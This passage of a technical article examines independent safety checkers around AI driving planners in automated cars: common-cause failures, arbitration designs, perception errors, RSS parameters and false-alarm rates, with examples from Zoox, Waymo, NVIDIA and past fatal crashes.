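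Suppose the car is required not to drive into a stationary vehicle. The checker's side must then be able to detect the vehicle and stop the car, whatever the planner proposes. The planner's good driving record doesn't help meet this requirement. If the checker takes its list of objects from the planner's network, that network must also meet the strict requirement, and separating the checker from the planner has achieved very little.

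Even a valid split reduces only the risk from faults. Hanselaar and colleagues cite a study of automated-system disengagements during test drives, in which faults caused 14% of the disengagements and functional insufficiencies caused another 69%. A functional insufficiency means that the system works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers these insufficiencies, so a checker can meet ASIL D and still have a rule that doesn't suit the driving situation.

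ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in 2024, extends this framework to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, training data, testing and the evidence for an overall safety argument. It also covers architectural measures that control or limit the failures of AI components. A conventional checker around a learned planner is one such measure, and the checker itself remains subject to ISO 26262. If the checker contains a neural network, its developers have to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to it too, and they lose much of the advantage of having a simple component to verify.

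### When the planner and the checker make the same mistake

Suppose the planner proposes something unsafe once every 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an unsafe plan gets through once every 10 million hours. No company could establish a rate that low by test driving alone before a release, so being able to multiply the two failure rates is a large part of a checker's appeal.

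The result changes drastically if some unsafe plans have the same cause as a miss by the checker. The checker then misses all of those plans, and one in 1,000 of the rest:

| Unsafe plans that share a cause with a miss | How often an unsafe plan gets through |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 10 million hours |
| 0.1% | Once in 5 million hours |
| 1% | Once in about 900,000 hours |
| 10% | Once in about 100,000 hours |

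If a tenth of the unsafe plans have a cause that also makes the checker miss them, the car is about a hundred times less safe than the multiplication suggests. Improving the checker's rules hardly helps, because even if it missed only one in a million of the other unsafe plans, an unsafe plan would still get through about once in 100,000 hours.

It is also hard to show that shared causes are rare. To be 95% confident that they account for less than 1% of unsafe plans, developers would need to examine about 300 unsafe plans and find no shared cause in any of them. At one unsafe plan every 10,000 hours, this would take 3 million hours of driving. A simulator could produce unsafe plans faster, but only from the kinds of failure its developers had thought to include.

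A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes both the planner and the checker fail. Low sun may blind the cameras that both use, unless the checker has its own sensors. Both may rely on the same outdated map or share a computer that overheats. Two teams working independently may make the same wrong assumption about how cyclists behave. Törngren and colleagues note that the limits of a driving function show up only in particular situations. If heavy rain is hard for the planner, it is probably hard for the checker too, so they tend to fail at the same time.

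The team assigns the two channels to detect most of each other's faults while the car drives, but relies on good development practice to deal with common-cause faults. Running two copies of the same software does not help with these, because both copies make the same mistake and their outputs agree. Building the components differently should help, but the benefit is hard to quantify. For this reason, according to Törngren and colleagues, American aviation guidance discourages developers from relying mainly on several independently written versions of a program.

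Hanselaar and colleagues simulated what happens when errors are shared. They compared a planner without a checker to five designs:

- **Simple checker:** a second channel with its own picture of the road tests each plan and stops the car if the plan looks dangerous.
- **Combined picture:** the planner may use only space that both channels consider free.
- **RSS with three pictures:** the checker tests commands against RSS limits in the planner's picture and two others, and replaces those that break a limit.
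- **Safety Shell with two or three channels:** the team's own design, in which complete driving systems run in parallel and a component called the arbiter chooses between them.

The table shows the results for tests in which the software failed to detect either a pedestrian walking in the lane or an oncoming vehicle at a junction. The team ran each test at 18 speeds between 8 and 25 metres per second.

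| Design | Collisions, error in first channel only | Reached destination | Collisions, same error in first two channels | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Simple checker | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Combined picture | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RSS with three pictures | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

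Every design with a check prevented every collision when only one channel had an error. When two channels had the same error, the designs with only two views of the road were no safer than a car without a checker. The three-channel designs succeeded because the researchers had left the third channel free of the error. The results don't show how often real channels would share an error.

A shared planning error did much less damage. When both channels detected the obstacle correctly but planned a dangerous path, all five designs avoided every collision, because the check compared the path with correct information about the obstacle. A checker therefore protects better against bad planning than against bad perception. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation probably overestimates the performance of real safety channels, which are usually simpler. The simulated second and third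 channels detected objects as well as the first, and predicted their movements correctly for three seconds unless the test included a prediction error.

### When to switch and who wins a disagreement

If the planner's data show an empty road and the checker's data show a pedestrian, at least one is wrong, but the car has no direct way to determine which. The usual solution is to follow the checker and switch to the fallback. This is reasonable when the fallback is harmless, but less reasonable when it is an emergency stop in front of other traffic.

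Hanselaar and colleagues tested this with pedestrians who existed only in the second channel's picture. With the simple checker, the car braked at 8 metres per second squared and never reached its destination. With the combined picture, the car always reached its destination, and its peak braking averaged 0.6 metres per second squared on a straight road and 3.5 at a junction, because the planner had information about the supposed pedestrian early and could plan around it. The Safety Shell did about equally well. With RSS and three pictures, the car braked as hard as with the simple checker. It never reached its destination on the straight road but did in 89% of the runs at the junction.

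The Safety Shell avoids many false interventions by waiting. Every tenth of a second, it tests each channel's plan against every channel's picture of the road and calculates how long the car could follow the plan before it would be too late for an emergency manoeuvre. With the settings in the tests, the arbiter then works as follows:

1. If the time left is at least 1.9 seconds, the plan counts as safe.
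2. If the time left for the current channel falls to 1.5 seconds, the arbiter switches to the second channel, provided that channel's own plan is safe.
3. If the second channel has no safe plan, the arbiter considers the third when 1.0 second is left.
4. If no channel has a safe plan and the time left falls to 0.4 seconds, the emergency manoeuvre begins.

In one test, the first channel placed a pedestrian too far from the road, while the second detected that he was about to cross. The first channel's plan had 1.6 seconds left, so the arbiter kept it in case the channel corrected itself. A tenth of a second later, with 1.5 seconds left, the arbiter switched. The car continued safely without emergency braking.

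Waiting uses up part of the safety margin. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 8 metres in 0.4 seconds. If the engineers assume braking at 8 metres per second squared and the brakes deliver only 6, the car needs 33 metres to stop instead of 25, which leaves no margin. The timing also depends on how much risk counts as unacceptable, a threshold the researchers set by subjective judgement.

A car can be in danger even when its planner is working correctly. If another driver swerves in front of the car, the planner may already be doing the best thing possible. In the design by Törngren and colleagues, the main channel therefore gets the first chance to respond. The supervisor takes over if the main channel does not start its safety manoeuvre, or if it shows signs of an internal error, such as a difference between the path it planned and the path the car is following. Törngren and colleagues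 acknowledge that they found it hard to define conditions that cover all relevant dangers.

There is no settled rule for when to give control back either. TUM's safety layer returns to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes. The Safety Shell returns to a preferred channel if that channel's plan is safe and at least two seconds have passed since the last switch. This delay prevents the car from switching back and forth, and it doesn't apply to switches made for safety reasons. Törngren and colleagues leave the question to future work.

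If the supervisor never gives control back, every false intervention ends the journey. But if it gives control back too readily, the planner may still be faulty. A planner that lost track of a cyclist may seem to work again once the cyclist is out of view. The Safety Shell can lower a channel's rank if its plans are repeatedly dangerous, but the researchers switched this feature off because their test drives were too short for it to matter.

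The Safety Shell reached its destination most often because its fallbacks were complete driving systems. These fallbacks are also its main disadvantage, because a second complete planner is expensive and as hard to verify as the first. The safety argument therefore still depends on the arbiter, the representations of the road and the emergency manoeuvre. To limit the cost, the team gave the third channel a top speed of 50 km/h.

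### When stopping is dangerous

Many designs in this field end with the car standing still. This is usually safe on a quiet city street, but Törngren and colleagues call it risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel, and Hanselaar and colleagues add railway crossings.

Suppose the ego vehicle stops in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, where the driver of an approaching car can see it only from 100 metres away. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second. If the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 135 metres to stop, so it hits the ego vehicle at about 19 metres per second (67 km/h). Under RSS, the driver behind would probably be responsible, since a reasonable driver slows down when the view is blocked, but people in both cars could still be hurt.

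Moving to the hard shoulder is safer but requires a much more capable fallback. A car that takes ten seconds to cross two lanes at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres. The fallback has to detect traffic, find gaps and steer throughout, just after the main planner has failed. In a tunnel without a shoulder, it may have to drive on to the exit. The central conflict in the design is that a fallback that can cope with a motorway is much harder to verify than one that only brakes.

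A manufacturer can partly avoid the conflict by restricting where the car drives. A shuttle that never exceeds 30 km/h and stays off motorways can nearly always stop. A car that drives everywhere has a safe fallback only in some places.

A vehicle can also be right to stop but wrong in how it moves next. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally safer than staying in a traffic lane, but she was underneath it and was dragged about 6 metres.

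NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a related defect at Zoox, which builds and operates its own robotaxis. The defect affected vehicles that were stationary, moving at less than 0.5 metres per second or about to set off. In rare cases, such a vehicle could start moving without continuing to detect a person lying on the ground right beside it. The company considered it highly unlikely that the software would lose track of someone at higher speeds. A separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, so a person lying beside the car because of a collision would be noticed, but someone can end up there without an impact that the car detects.

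A car that has stopped therefore needs a check before it moves off again. Under RSS, a stationary vehicle in a dangerous situation must not start moving. This rule alone would not have prevented the defect at Zoox, because the software must register that a person is there before it can classify the situation as dangerous.

### What developers say about their own systems

Companies decide what to publish about their safety layers, so the descriptions below are their own claims unless another source is named. The companies describe in some detail how the components are arranged but publish little about how often those components fail together.

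**Zoox.** According to Zoox (2026), an extra collision check uses its own perception and algorithms to judge each trajectory that the main software plans, and it can intervene. Of the developers here, Zoox makes the most explicit claim of independence. A company job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, says that the checker detects obstacles with a mixture of geometric calculations and deep learning, so it is not purely rule-based.

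*Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022), a patent application for the company, describes a main system that sends two trajectories, one for normal driving and one for a contingency such as slowing down. A secondary system checks whether a trajectory avoids a collision, fits the car's current position and is physically possible. It selects the normal trajectory if that is valid and otherwise turns to the contingency. Because the main system plans both, an error in how it perceives the road could make both unsafe, so the secondary system has to be able to reject both. The patent application does not prove that the cars on the road work this way.

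Zoox follows ISO 26262 for the vehicle's sensors, computers, firmware and the controllers for its steering and brakes, and tests them by introducing faults. For the driving software, it estimates rates of collisions, injuries and deaths from simulation and road data. Its published description does not say how often the collision check intervenes or how many unsafe plans it misses. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that Zoox's framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

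The Next Web (2026) counts the separate checker among the unusual parts of Zoox's approach, but the idea is older. Törngren and colleagues found independent collision avoidance in the safety reports that General Motors and Waymo had published by 2018. They complained that the reports gave little detail on how the cars resolved disagreements between channels.

Waymo calls its independent validation layer a "hard backstop". The company says the layer uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI. These methods may help the layer handle situations that are hard to describe in rules, but they make it harder to verify than a set of formulas.

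It is also unclear how independent the layer is. In its 2025 account of its main AI model, Waymo writes that one component, the World Decoder, generates both the vehicle's trajectories and signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies heavily on those signals, an error in the decoder or in the sensor processing before it could affect both a trajectory and its check. The layer may have other sources of information that Waymo has not described.

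NVIDIA introduced Halos in 2025 as the name for its whole range of vehicle hardware, software and safety research, though it is sometimes taken for a checker. Halos includes a safety layer in software and a laboratory that inspects partners' systems. The laboratory's accreditation covers ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, but it concerns the laboratory's competence and does not show that a particular car meets either standard.

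The conventional software that runs beside the Alpamayo network is part of DRIVE AV, NVIDIA's driving software. NVIDIA calls it "safety-certified", and Kani says that it provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, which would make it a possible fallback as well as a check. Constellation Research reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" between the network and the conventional software. The evaluator presumably selects which of them drives, but NVIDIA does not explain the evaluator's rules in its short descriptions.

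The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this software as a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to supervise it and is the final fallback. A robotaxi has no driver, so the same pair of systems would have to meet a much stricter requirement.

Mobileye uses RSS to limit what its planner may do. For errors that RSS cannot catch, such as a missed vehicle, it describes a design with a primary system, a fallback and a guardian that checks the primary system. If the guardian accepts the primary system's output, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three parts are wrong at the same moment, so the benefit depends on how often the parts fail for the same reason.

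**Tesla and Wayve** rely more heavily on learning. In 2024, Tesla said version 12 of its driver-assistance software replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single neural network. Wayve, a British developer, promotes a network that learns general driving skills and does not need a detailed map of every city.

They argue that written rules fail in the situations that make driving hard. A car may have to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, or edge into a gap smaller than a distance formula allows. Engineers cannot list all such exceptions, whereas a network can learn them from examples and improves with each new batch of data. A conventional fallback that drives only in emergencies gets little use on real roads, so it may drive worse than the network when it takes over.

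Other sources support parts of this case. Waymo itself prefers to learn what matters from data rather than rely on "brittle human priors", and Hanselaar and colleagues accept that complex situations can require responses that RSS and the Safety Force Field do not allow. In their simulations, the designs with the simplest fallbacks failed most often to reach their destination.

These are strong reasons to have a learned planner and to keep the rules around it few, but weaker reasons to have no separate check at all. A checker that acts only when a collision is close does not need to know when a car may cross a solid line. More training data also does not remove the mistakes that a network makes without any sign of uncertainty, and only something outside the network can catch those. A person supervising the car can do this. Once nobody does, a company that relies on learning alone has to show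 that its planner's rate of unsafe plans is low enough.

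## When the checker is given a wrong picture of the road

The argument for checking an AI planner also depends on the checker receiving a correct picture of the road. If the picture is wrong, a checker with correct rules can still approve a plan that ends in a crash.

### What each kind of error does to a correct rule

Missing an object is the most harmful error, because the checker never applies the rule to that object. If the car ahead is not on the list of objects, RSS requires no distance from it, however cautious its settings are.

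If the checker is given the wrong position for an object, the direction of the error matters. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which presents the design of a second obstacle detector for automated cars, points out that underestimating a distance only makes the car more cautious, whereas overestimating it undermines every decision based on it. Sideways errors can be just as serious. A one-degree error in the measured angle to an object 100 metres ahead shifts its apparent position by 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of the ego vehicle's lane can appear to be on the lane marking.

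An error in speed makes the required gap too long or too short, while an error in class makes the checker use the wrong assumptions about how a road user can move. Suppose the checker assumes that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, and the software mistakes a cyclist riding at 6 metres per second for a pedestrian. After two seconds, the cyclist has moved 12 metres, but the reachable set extends only 4 metres.

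When the software reports an object that isn't there, the checker intervenes unnecessarily. Developers can make this rarer by requiring stronger evidence before the software reports an object, but the software then misses more real ones. *HALO* (2025), a safety architecture for racing cars, describes how the car may swerve to avoid something that appears for a fraction of a second if the evidence threshold is too low, and how the software may miss another car on the track if it is too high. A middle setting makes both errors rarer but does not eliminate either.

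RSS makes assumptions about what might emerge from areas hidden from view, but these help only if the software marks those areas as unknown rather than free. Bansal and colleagues note that a car does not need to detect an object completely hidden behind a wall, since avoiding the wall also avoids the object. This holds only while the object stays behind the wall, as a parked car would, and fails if a child runs out.

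### How much a small error matters

In the earlier example of two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, RSS requires a gap of 79 metres. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps exactly the gap that its checker calculates, one value is wrong, and the leader brakes as hard as it can:

| Error | Missing distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speed overestimated by 1 m/s | 4 m | 5.5 m/s (20 km/h) |
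| Gap overestimated by 4 m | 4 m | 5.7 m/s (20 km/h) |
| Response takes 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s | 5 m | 6.1 m/s (22 km/h) |
| Leader brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8 | 6 m | 7.1 m/s (25 km/h) |
| Ego vehicle's own speed underestimated by 1 m/s | 8 m | 8.1 m/s (29 km/h) |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 40 m | 15.5 m/s (56 km/h) |

Each small measurement error increases the required gap by a few metres, though several can add up. Weaker brakes increase it far more, because the ego vehicle's braking distance is inversely proportional to its deceleration. A drop in deceleration from 4 to 3 metres per second squared adds 40 metres, and a further drop to 2 adds another 80. If the whole road is slippery and both cars can brake only half as hard as assumed, the required gap is 143 metres.

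### Friction, slopes and the condition of the car

Koopman, Osyk and Weast examine these physical limits in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Their criticism comes partly from within Intel, where Weast worked. Intel funded the study and owned Mobileye, the company that developed RSS.

Friction between tyres and road limits how hard a car can brake. On a downhill slope, gravity also works against the brakes, so the greatest possible deceleration is

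b = g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

Here g is 9.8 metres per second squared, μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the angle of the slope. With μ = 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt, a car can brake at 7.8 metres per second squared on the flat and 6.8 down a 10% slope. On ice with μ = 0.1, it can brake at 1 metre per second squared on the flat and 0.5 down a 5% slope. Down a 10% slope, it cannot slow down at all.

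Bends also reduce the braking available, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the vehicle. If they can supply 8 metres per second squared in total and the bend requires 5, √(8² − 5²) ≈ 6.2 remains for braking.

The condition of the car also changes these figures. Overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres and worn tread weaken the ego vehicle's braking. The leader may brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. The two cars' tyres may also follow slightly different paths, so in snow the leader might brake on a cleared track while the ego vehicle is on ice.

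A manufacturer could assume the worst case everywhere, but the car would then keep gaps so large that other drivers would hardly tolerate them on a warm summer day. In an example from Koopman and colleagues, the ego vehicle is on ice behind a leader on a good surface, and both travel at 25 metres per second. The required gap is more than half a kilometre. Even a large gap can fail in a steep, icy valley, where the leader may slide down one side, partly up the other and then back into the ego vehicle.

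### Separate proofs for separate conditions

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which the car may drive into many small sets, which they call micro-operational design domains. One set might cover flat, dry motorways and another icy hills. Engineers use RSS to calculate the worst-case gap for each set, and the car switches between sets as conditions change.

Developers would create a separate set only where it allows a noticeably shorter gap and the car can reliably detect the difference. For example, the car might occasionally test its brakes to confirm that they still work as assumed. When choosing a set, the car can also account for likely dangers that its sensors have not detected. It could switch to the icy set before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or slow down sharply when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow.

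Koopman and colleagues reject putting probability distributions into the RSS formula because it would give up much of the benefit of a proof. With their method, the proof holds within each set, and the only uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right one. This makes the remaining risk easier to identify but does not remove it, since a car that mistakes ice for a wet road will keep the wrong gap.

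The car also has to switch its braking assumption well before the slippery section. If it changes it from 4 to 3 metres per second squared while travelling at 30 metres per second, it is immediately 40 metres too close to the car ahead. The paper proposes this method but does not test it, and leaves the mathematics of switching to future work.

### Rules tested with a real perception system's output

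Most tests of RSS take exact positions from the simulator. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) instead ran RSS and time to collision on the output of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo processed simulated camera and lidar data, so the input to the rules included its perception errors. The researchers measured how well each rule predicted collisions.

Of 75 motorway drives in which vehicles cut in, 25 ended in a collision. RSS raised an alarm in 10 drives, 3 of which ended in a collision. Time to collision detected none of the 25 collisions. At an unprotected junction, 99 of 132 drives ended in a collision. RSS detected 32 of these collisions and raised 8 false alarms. With the looser of two alarm thresholds, time to collision raised an alarm in all 132 drives and so detected all 99 collisions.

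The results do not show that perception errors caused the misses, because the team did not repeat the test with exact data. The scoring also puts RSS at a disadvantage. An individual alarm counted as correct only if a collision followed within three seconds, but RSS requires a response as soon as the distance becomes unsafe, which may be more than three seconds before a collision. The car did not follow the RSS limits during the test, so the results show how well RSS works as a warning, not how many crashes it would prevent.

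A learned monitor that used signals from the whole driving system detected all 25 motorway collisions, but it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 collision-free drives. Cheng and colleagues set its threshold to allow false alarms in about 5% of safe moments. In a drive with hundreds of such moments, even a low rate makes at least one false alarm likely.

### Adding margins for measurement errors

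If engineers know how large the measurement errors can be, the checker can assume the worst combination. Suppose the measured gap could be wrong by 2 metres, the leader's speed by 1 metre per second and the ego vehicle's speed by 0.2 metres per second. In the 30 metres per second example, the checker subtracts 2 metres from the measured gap and uses speeds of 29 metres per second for the leader and 30.2 for the ego vehicle. The measured gap then has to be about 86 metres instead of 79.

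This method preserves the guarantee as long as the errors stay within the assumed limits, but sensor errors rarely have a strict limit. If they follow a normal distribution, an error of more than three standard deviations in the dangerous direction occurs about once in 740 measurements. With ten independent measurements a second, this happens about once every 74 seconds. A margin of five standard deviations reduces this to about once in four days of continuous driving.

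Real measurement errors include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, and a cause such as spray from a lorry can affect many measurements in a row. Averaging more measurements reduces random noise, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that a car could collect enough in the short time it has to react. A margin around an object's measured position does not help if the software has missed the object altogether.

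### Limiting speed to what the car can detect

A car can also drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects obstacles. The distance covered before the brakes act, plus the braking distance, must not exceed this detection range D. Bansal and colleagues solve this condition for the highest safe speed:

v_max = √((bL)² + 2bD) − bL

Here b is the car's braking and L is the delay. They also subtract a small safety margin from D, which the following table leaves out:

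| Detection range | Braking 7.5 m/s², delay 0.01 s | Braking 4 m/s², delay 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 33.5 m/s (120 km/h) | 22.6 m/s (81 km/h) |
| 21 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) | 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) |
| 7.5 m | 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) | 6.0 m/s (22 km/h) |
| 0.75 m | 3.3 m/s (12 km/h) | 1.2 m/s (4 km/h) |

The first row corresponds to the range of the roof lidar in Waymo's public driving data. The last two rows are based on a rule of thumb from Bansal and colleagues, who estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

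The 21-metre row corresponds to the paper's own simulation, where the calculated speed limit was 17.7 metres per second for an obstacle 75 centimetres high. The simulated lidar had a nominal range of 100 metres, but its beams were too widely spaced to guarantee detection of such an obstacle beyond about 21 metres. A lidar's specified range can therefore be a poor guide to safe speed. The assumed delay of 0.01 seconds is also optimistic, since the paper cites a running time of 0.04 seconds for the detection program alone.

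### A second, simpler obstacle detector

None of these measures helps if the software misses an object within range. Perception Simplex therefore gives the checker its own obstacle detector, based on geometry instead of a neural network. The main driving software still uses neural networks, and the checker intervenes only if its detector finds an obstacle that the main software has missed and that the car might hit.

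The detector, an existing program called Depth Clustering, uses a lidar that sends out a vertical stack of beams. In each direction, it works upwards from the lowest beam:

1. It assumes that the lowest beam hits the road.
2. It calculates the slope of the line between each measured point and the next one up. On a flat road, the slope is close to 0 degrees, and on an upright surface it is 90.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, it marks the upper point as part of an obstacle.
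4. It also marks all the points above that one as part of an obstacle.

If two beams hit an upright surface, the detector always detects it. The slope has to rise from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold. If only one beam hits the surface, detection depends on the obstacle's height and distance. Bansal and colleagues use this geometry to derive the minimum height at which the detector is certain to detect an obstacle at each distance. For the Waymo lidar, this minimum was below 50 centimetres at all distances within 75 metres.

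The detector doesn't identify what an obstacle is. The team argues that it doesn't have to, because a car that avoids all occupied space avoids every object in it. A change in how an obstacle is classified therefore cannot make it disappear from the checker's picture of the road.

Combined with the speed limit, this gives a guarantee. If the car stays below v_max, it will not hit a stationary obstacle of at least the specified height, even if the main software misses it. The guarantee has several conditions:

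- The lidar beams must return a signal, which fog, dust and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can prevent.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of the Waymo roof lidar reaches the road 6.7 metres away, so closer obstacles need additional sensors lower down.
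- The brakes must work as assumed.

The proof also covers an obstacle moving away, because the car has more room to stop, but not one that approaches or crosses the car's path. It covers missed obstacles but not falsely detected ones, so it sets no limit on false interventions.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and an automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. They attributed 153 of the apparent misses to labels that were too large or out of place, and ten to a vehicle that the detector had split in two.

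This result is encouraging but does not establish a very low failure rate. The true rate could be as high as one miss in 2,500 even if all 7,565 cases were independent, which they were not, because the same vehicle appears in many successive frames. The team also judged the doubtful cases itself.

In a simulation, researchers made the main software miss a vehicle ahead. At starting speeds below 17.7 metres per second, the car with a second detector did as well as one that braked from the first moment, which is the best possible outcome from braking. Some runs still ended in a collision because they began too close to the obstacle to stop. At higher speeds, the car with the second detector crashed more often than the one that braked immediately.

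*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small rover with a similar separation. Its learned controller uses camera images, while its safety monitor and backup controller use only lidar. The software reduces up to 300,000 lidar points to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. Such a simple picture is easy to inspect, but a car in traffic needs a much more detailed one.

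### Using the network's lane markings in the checker

Without information about lanes, the second detector may make the car stop for an obstacle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, therefore lets the checker use the lane markings that the network detects. The car still brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, but only eases off the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane.

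They allow the checker to use an output of the network only if neither that output nor the network's obstacle detection depends on the other. Lane detection meets this condition. The checker may not use an earlier processing step on which obstacle detection depends, because an error there could affect both the network and the checker.

The team tested this in CARLA with TransFuser++ and stationary obstacles that the network's commands ignored, with ten runs for each combination:

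| Design | Obstacle in the ego vehicle's lane | Obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collided in every run | Completed 10 of 10 routes |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, stopped in every run | Completed 1 of 10 routes |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, stopped in every run | Completed 7 of 10 routes |

In a separate test in nuPlan, the checker passed the position of the missed obstacle to a conventional planner instead of immediately stopping the car. The planner found a path around the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. In the other 10, it presumably did not change lanes early enough.

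The paper proves that the original guarantee still holds when the checker uses lane markings, but that guarantee covers only errors in obstacle detection. If lane detection also fails, the checker may treat an obstacle directly ahead as one in the next lane. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 20% of the time, an unchecked missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the checker half the time. When both errors occur, the crash risk is 20% with Perception Simplex, 40% with Synergistic Simplex and 60% without a checker.

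How often both errors occur together therefore matters. The researchers' definition of independence rules out one output feeding into the other but allows both to depend on the same sensor data. In their test, a single network produced the lanes and the obstacles, so glare or a fault early in the network could affect both. The tests do not measure this risk because the team assumed that lane detection was correct and the sensors worked.

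### Two fatal crashes

Bansal and colleagues focused on missed obstacles after reviewing four fatal crashes for the original Perception Simplex paper. In three, the software had not detected a large object in the car's path, and in the fourth it had ignored a pedestrian. All the cars had some form of automation, though not all were meant to drive without supervision. The researchers caution that these summaries describe how the software responded, not necessarily what caused the crashes.

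In May 2016, a Tesla collided with an articulated lorry near Williston, Florida. The driver-assistance software did not detect the lorry and took no evasive action. A trajectory check using the software's list of detected objects would have approved the plan to continue straight ahead, because the lorry was not on the list.

A separate lidar detector might well have found the lorry. If 64 beams are spread evenly over 20 degrees, they are about 28 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so about seven would hit the side of a trailer 2 metres high, and two are enough for detection. But the guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not apply to a lorry crossing the road.

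In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the Perception Simplex paper, the car's software ignored her because its classification of her changed. A trajectory check that used the software's final list of hazards would have missed her too, but one that used every detected object, regardless of class, could have tested the car's path against her position.

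Knowing the pedestrian's position might still not have been enough. Suppose a pedestrian is 2 metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, but the software restarts its speed estimate each time it reclassifies her. A check that treats her as stationary will pass the car's plan, although she will enter its path in 1.4 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 28 metres in that time and needs 33 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A worst-case check would have to allow for her stepping into the road, whatever her class or estimated speed.

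## How cautious the rules should be, and who sets the numbers

The sixth premise in the argument for checking an AI planner is that the checker's interventions prevent more harm than they cause. Even with correct information about the road, a checker can brake for a danger that never materialises, and sudden braking in traffic is itself a risk. How often a checker brakes like this depends largely on the numbers in its rules, such as the maximum braking assumed for the car ahead.

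### What a cautious assumption costs

The table shows how this number changes the RSS distance. As in the earlier example, both cars travel at 30 metres per second, and the ego vehicle responds after half a second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The last column shows how many 5-metre cars could use a lane in an hour if they all kept exactly the required distance.

| Hardest braking assumed for the leader | Required distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
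|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 23 m | 3,900 |
| 6 m/s² | 60 m | 1,650 |
| 8 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |
| 10 m/s² | 90 m | 1,130 |
| No limit | 135 m | 770 |

If the rules assume no limit on how hard the leader can brake, the checker has to treat it as a stationary obstacle, because it could stop on the spot. The ego vehicle then has to keep a gap as long as its whole stopping distance, and other drivers will keep moving into that gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

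The mildest assumption lets the ego vehicle follow at 23 metres, but an ordinary car on a dry road can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the leader brakes that hard and the ego vehicle does no more than RSS requires, they collide after 2.8 seconds at a speed difference of 14 metres per second (51 km/h). The ego vehicle would have followed the rule and still had the kind of crash the rule is meant to prevent. Under RSS, the leader would be responsible because it braked harder than the model assumes.

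*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the RSS parameters as a balance between safety and usefulness, which developers can adjust to what society expects in each place. It points out that human drivers don't expect the car ahead to brake like a racing car. This rules out assuming such hard braking but leaves a wide range of defensible values.

### How often a rare false alarm occurs

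A checker makes so many decisions that even a very low error rate produces frequent false interventions. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one in a million is a false alarm, the car brakes needlessly about every 28 hours. The table also gives the total for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day:

| False alarms per check | Time between false alarms in one car | False alarms in the fleet |
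|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 minutes | 36,000 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 28 hours | 360 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | 2,800 hours | 3 to 4 a day |
| 1 in 10 billion | 280,000 hours | 13 a year |

Pek's checker was far from these rates. In the drive with the most rejections, 54 of 6,157 checks were false alarms, or almost one in 100. The number of separate interventions was lower, because some events caused several false alarms in a row. Developers can require two consecutive alarms before the car brakes. This prevents braking for isolated errors but not for errors that last several checks, and it delays every justified intervention by a tenth of a second.

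Whether a given rate of needless braking is acceptable depends on how many crashes the checker prevents. If it prevents one crash every 10,000 hours and brakes needlessly every 28 hours, it brakes needlessly about 360 times for each crash it prevents. The checker then improves safety only if fewer than one in 360 of these needless interventions causes an equally serious crash.

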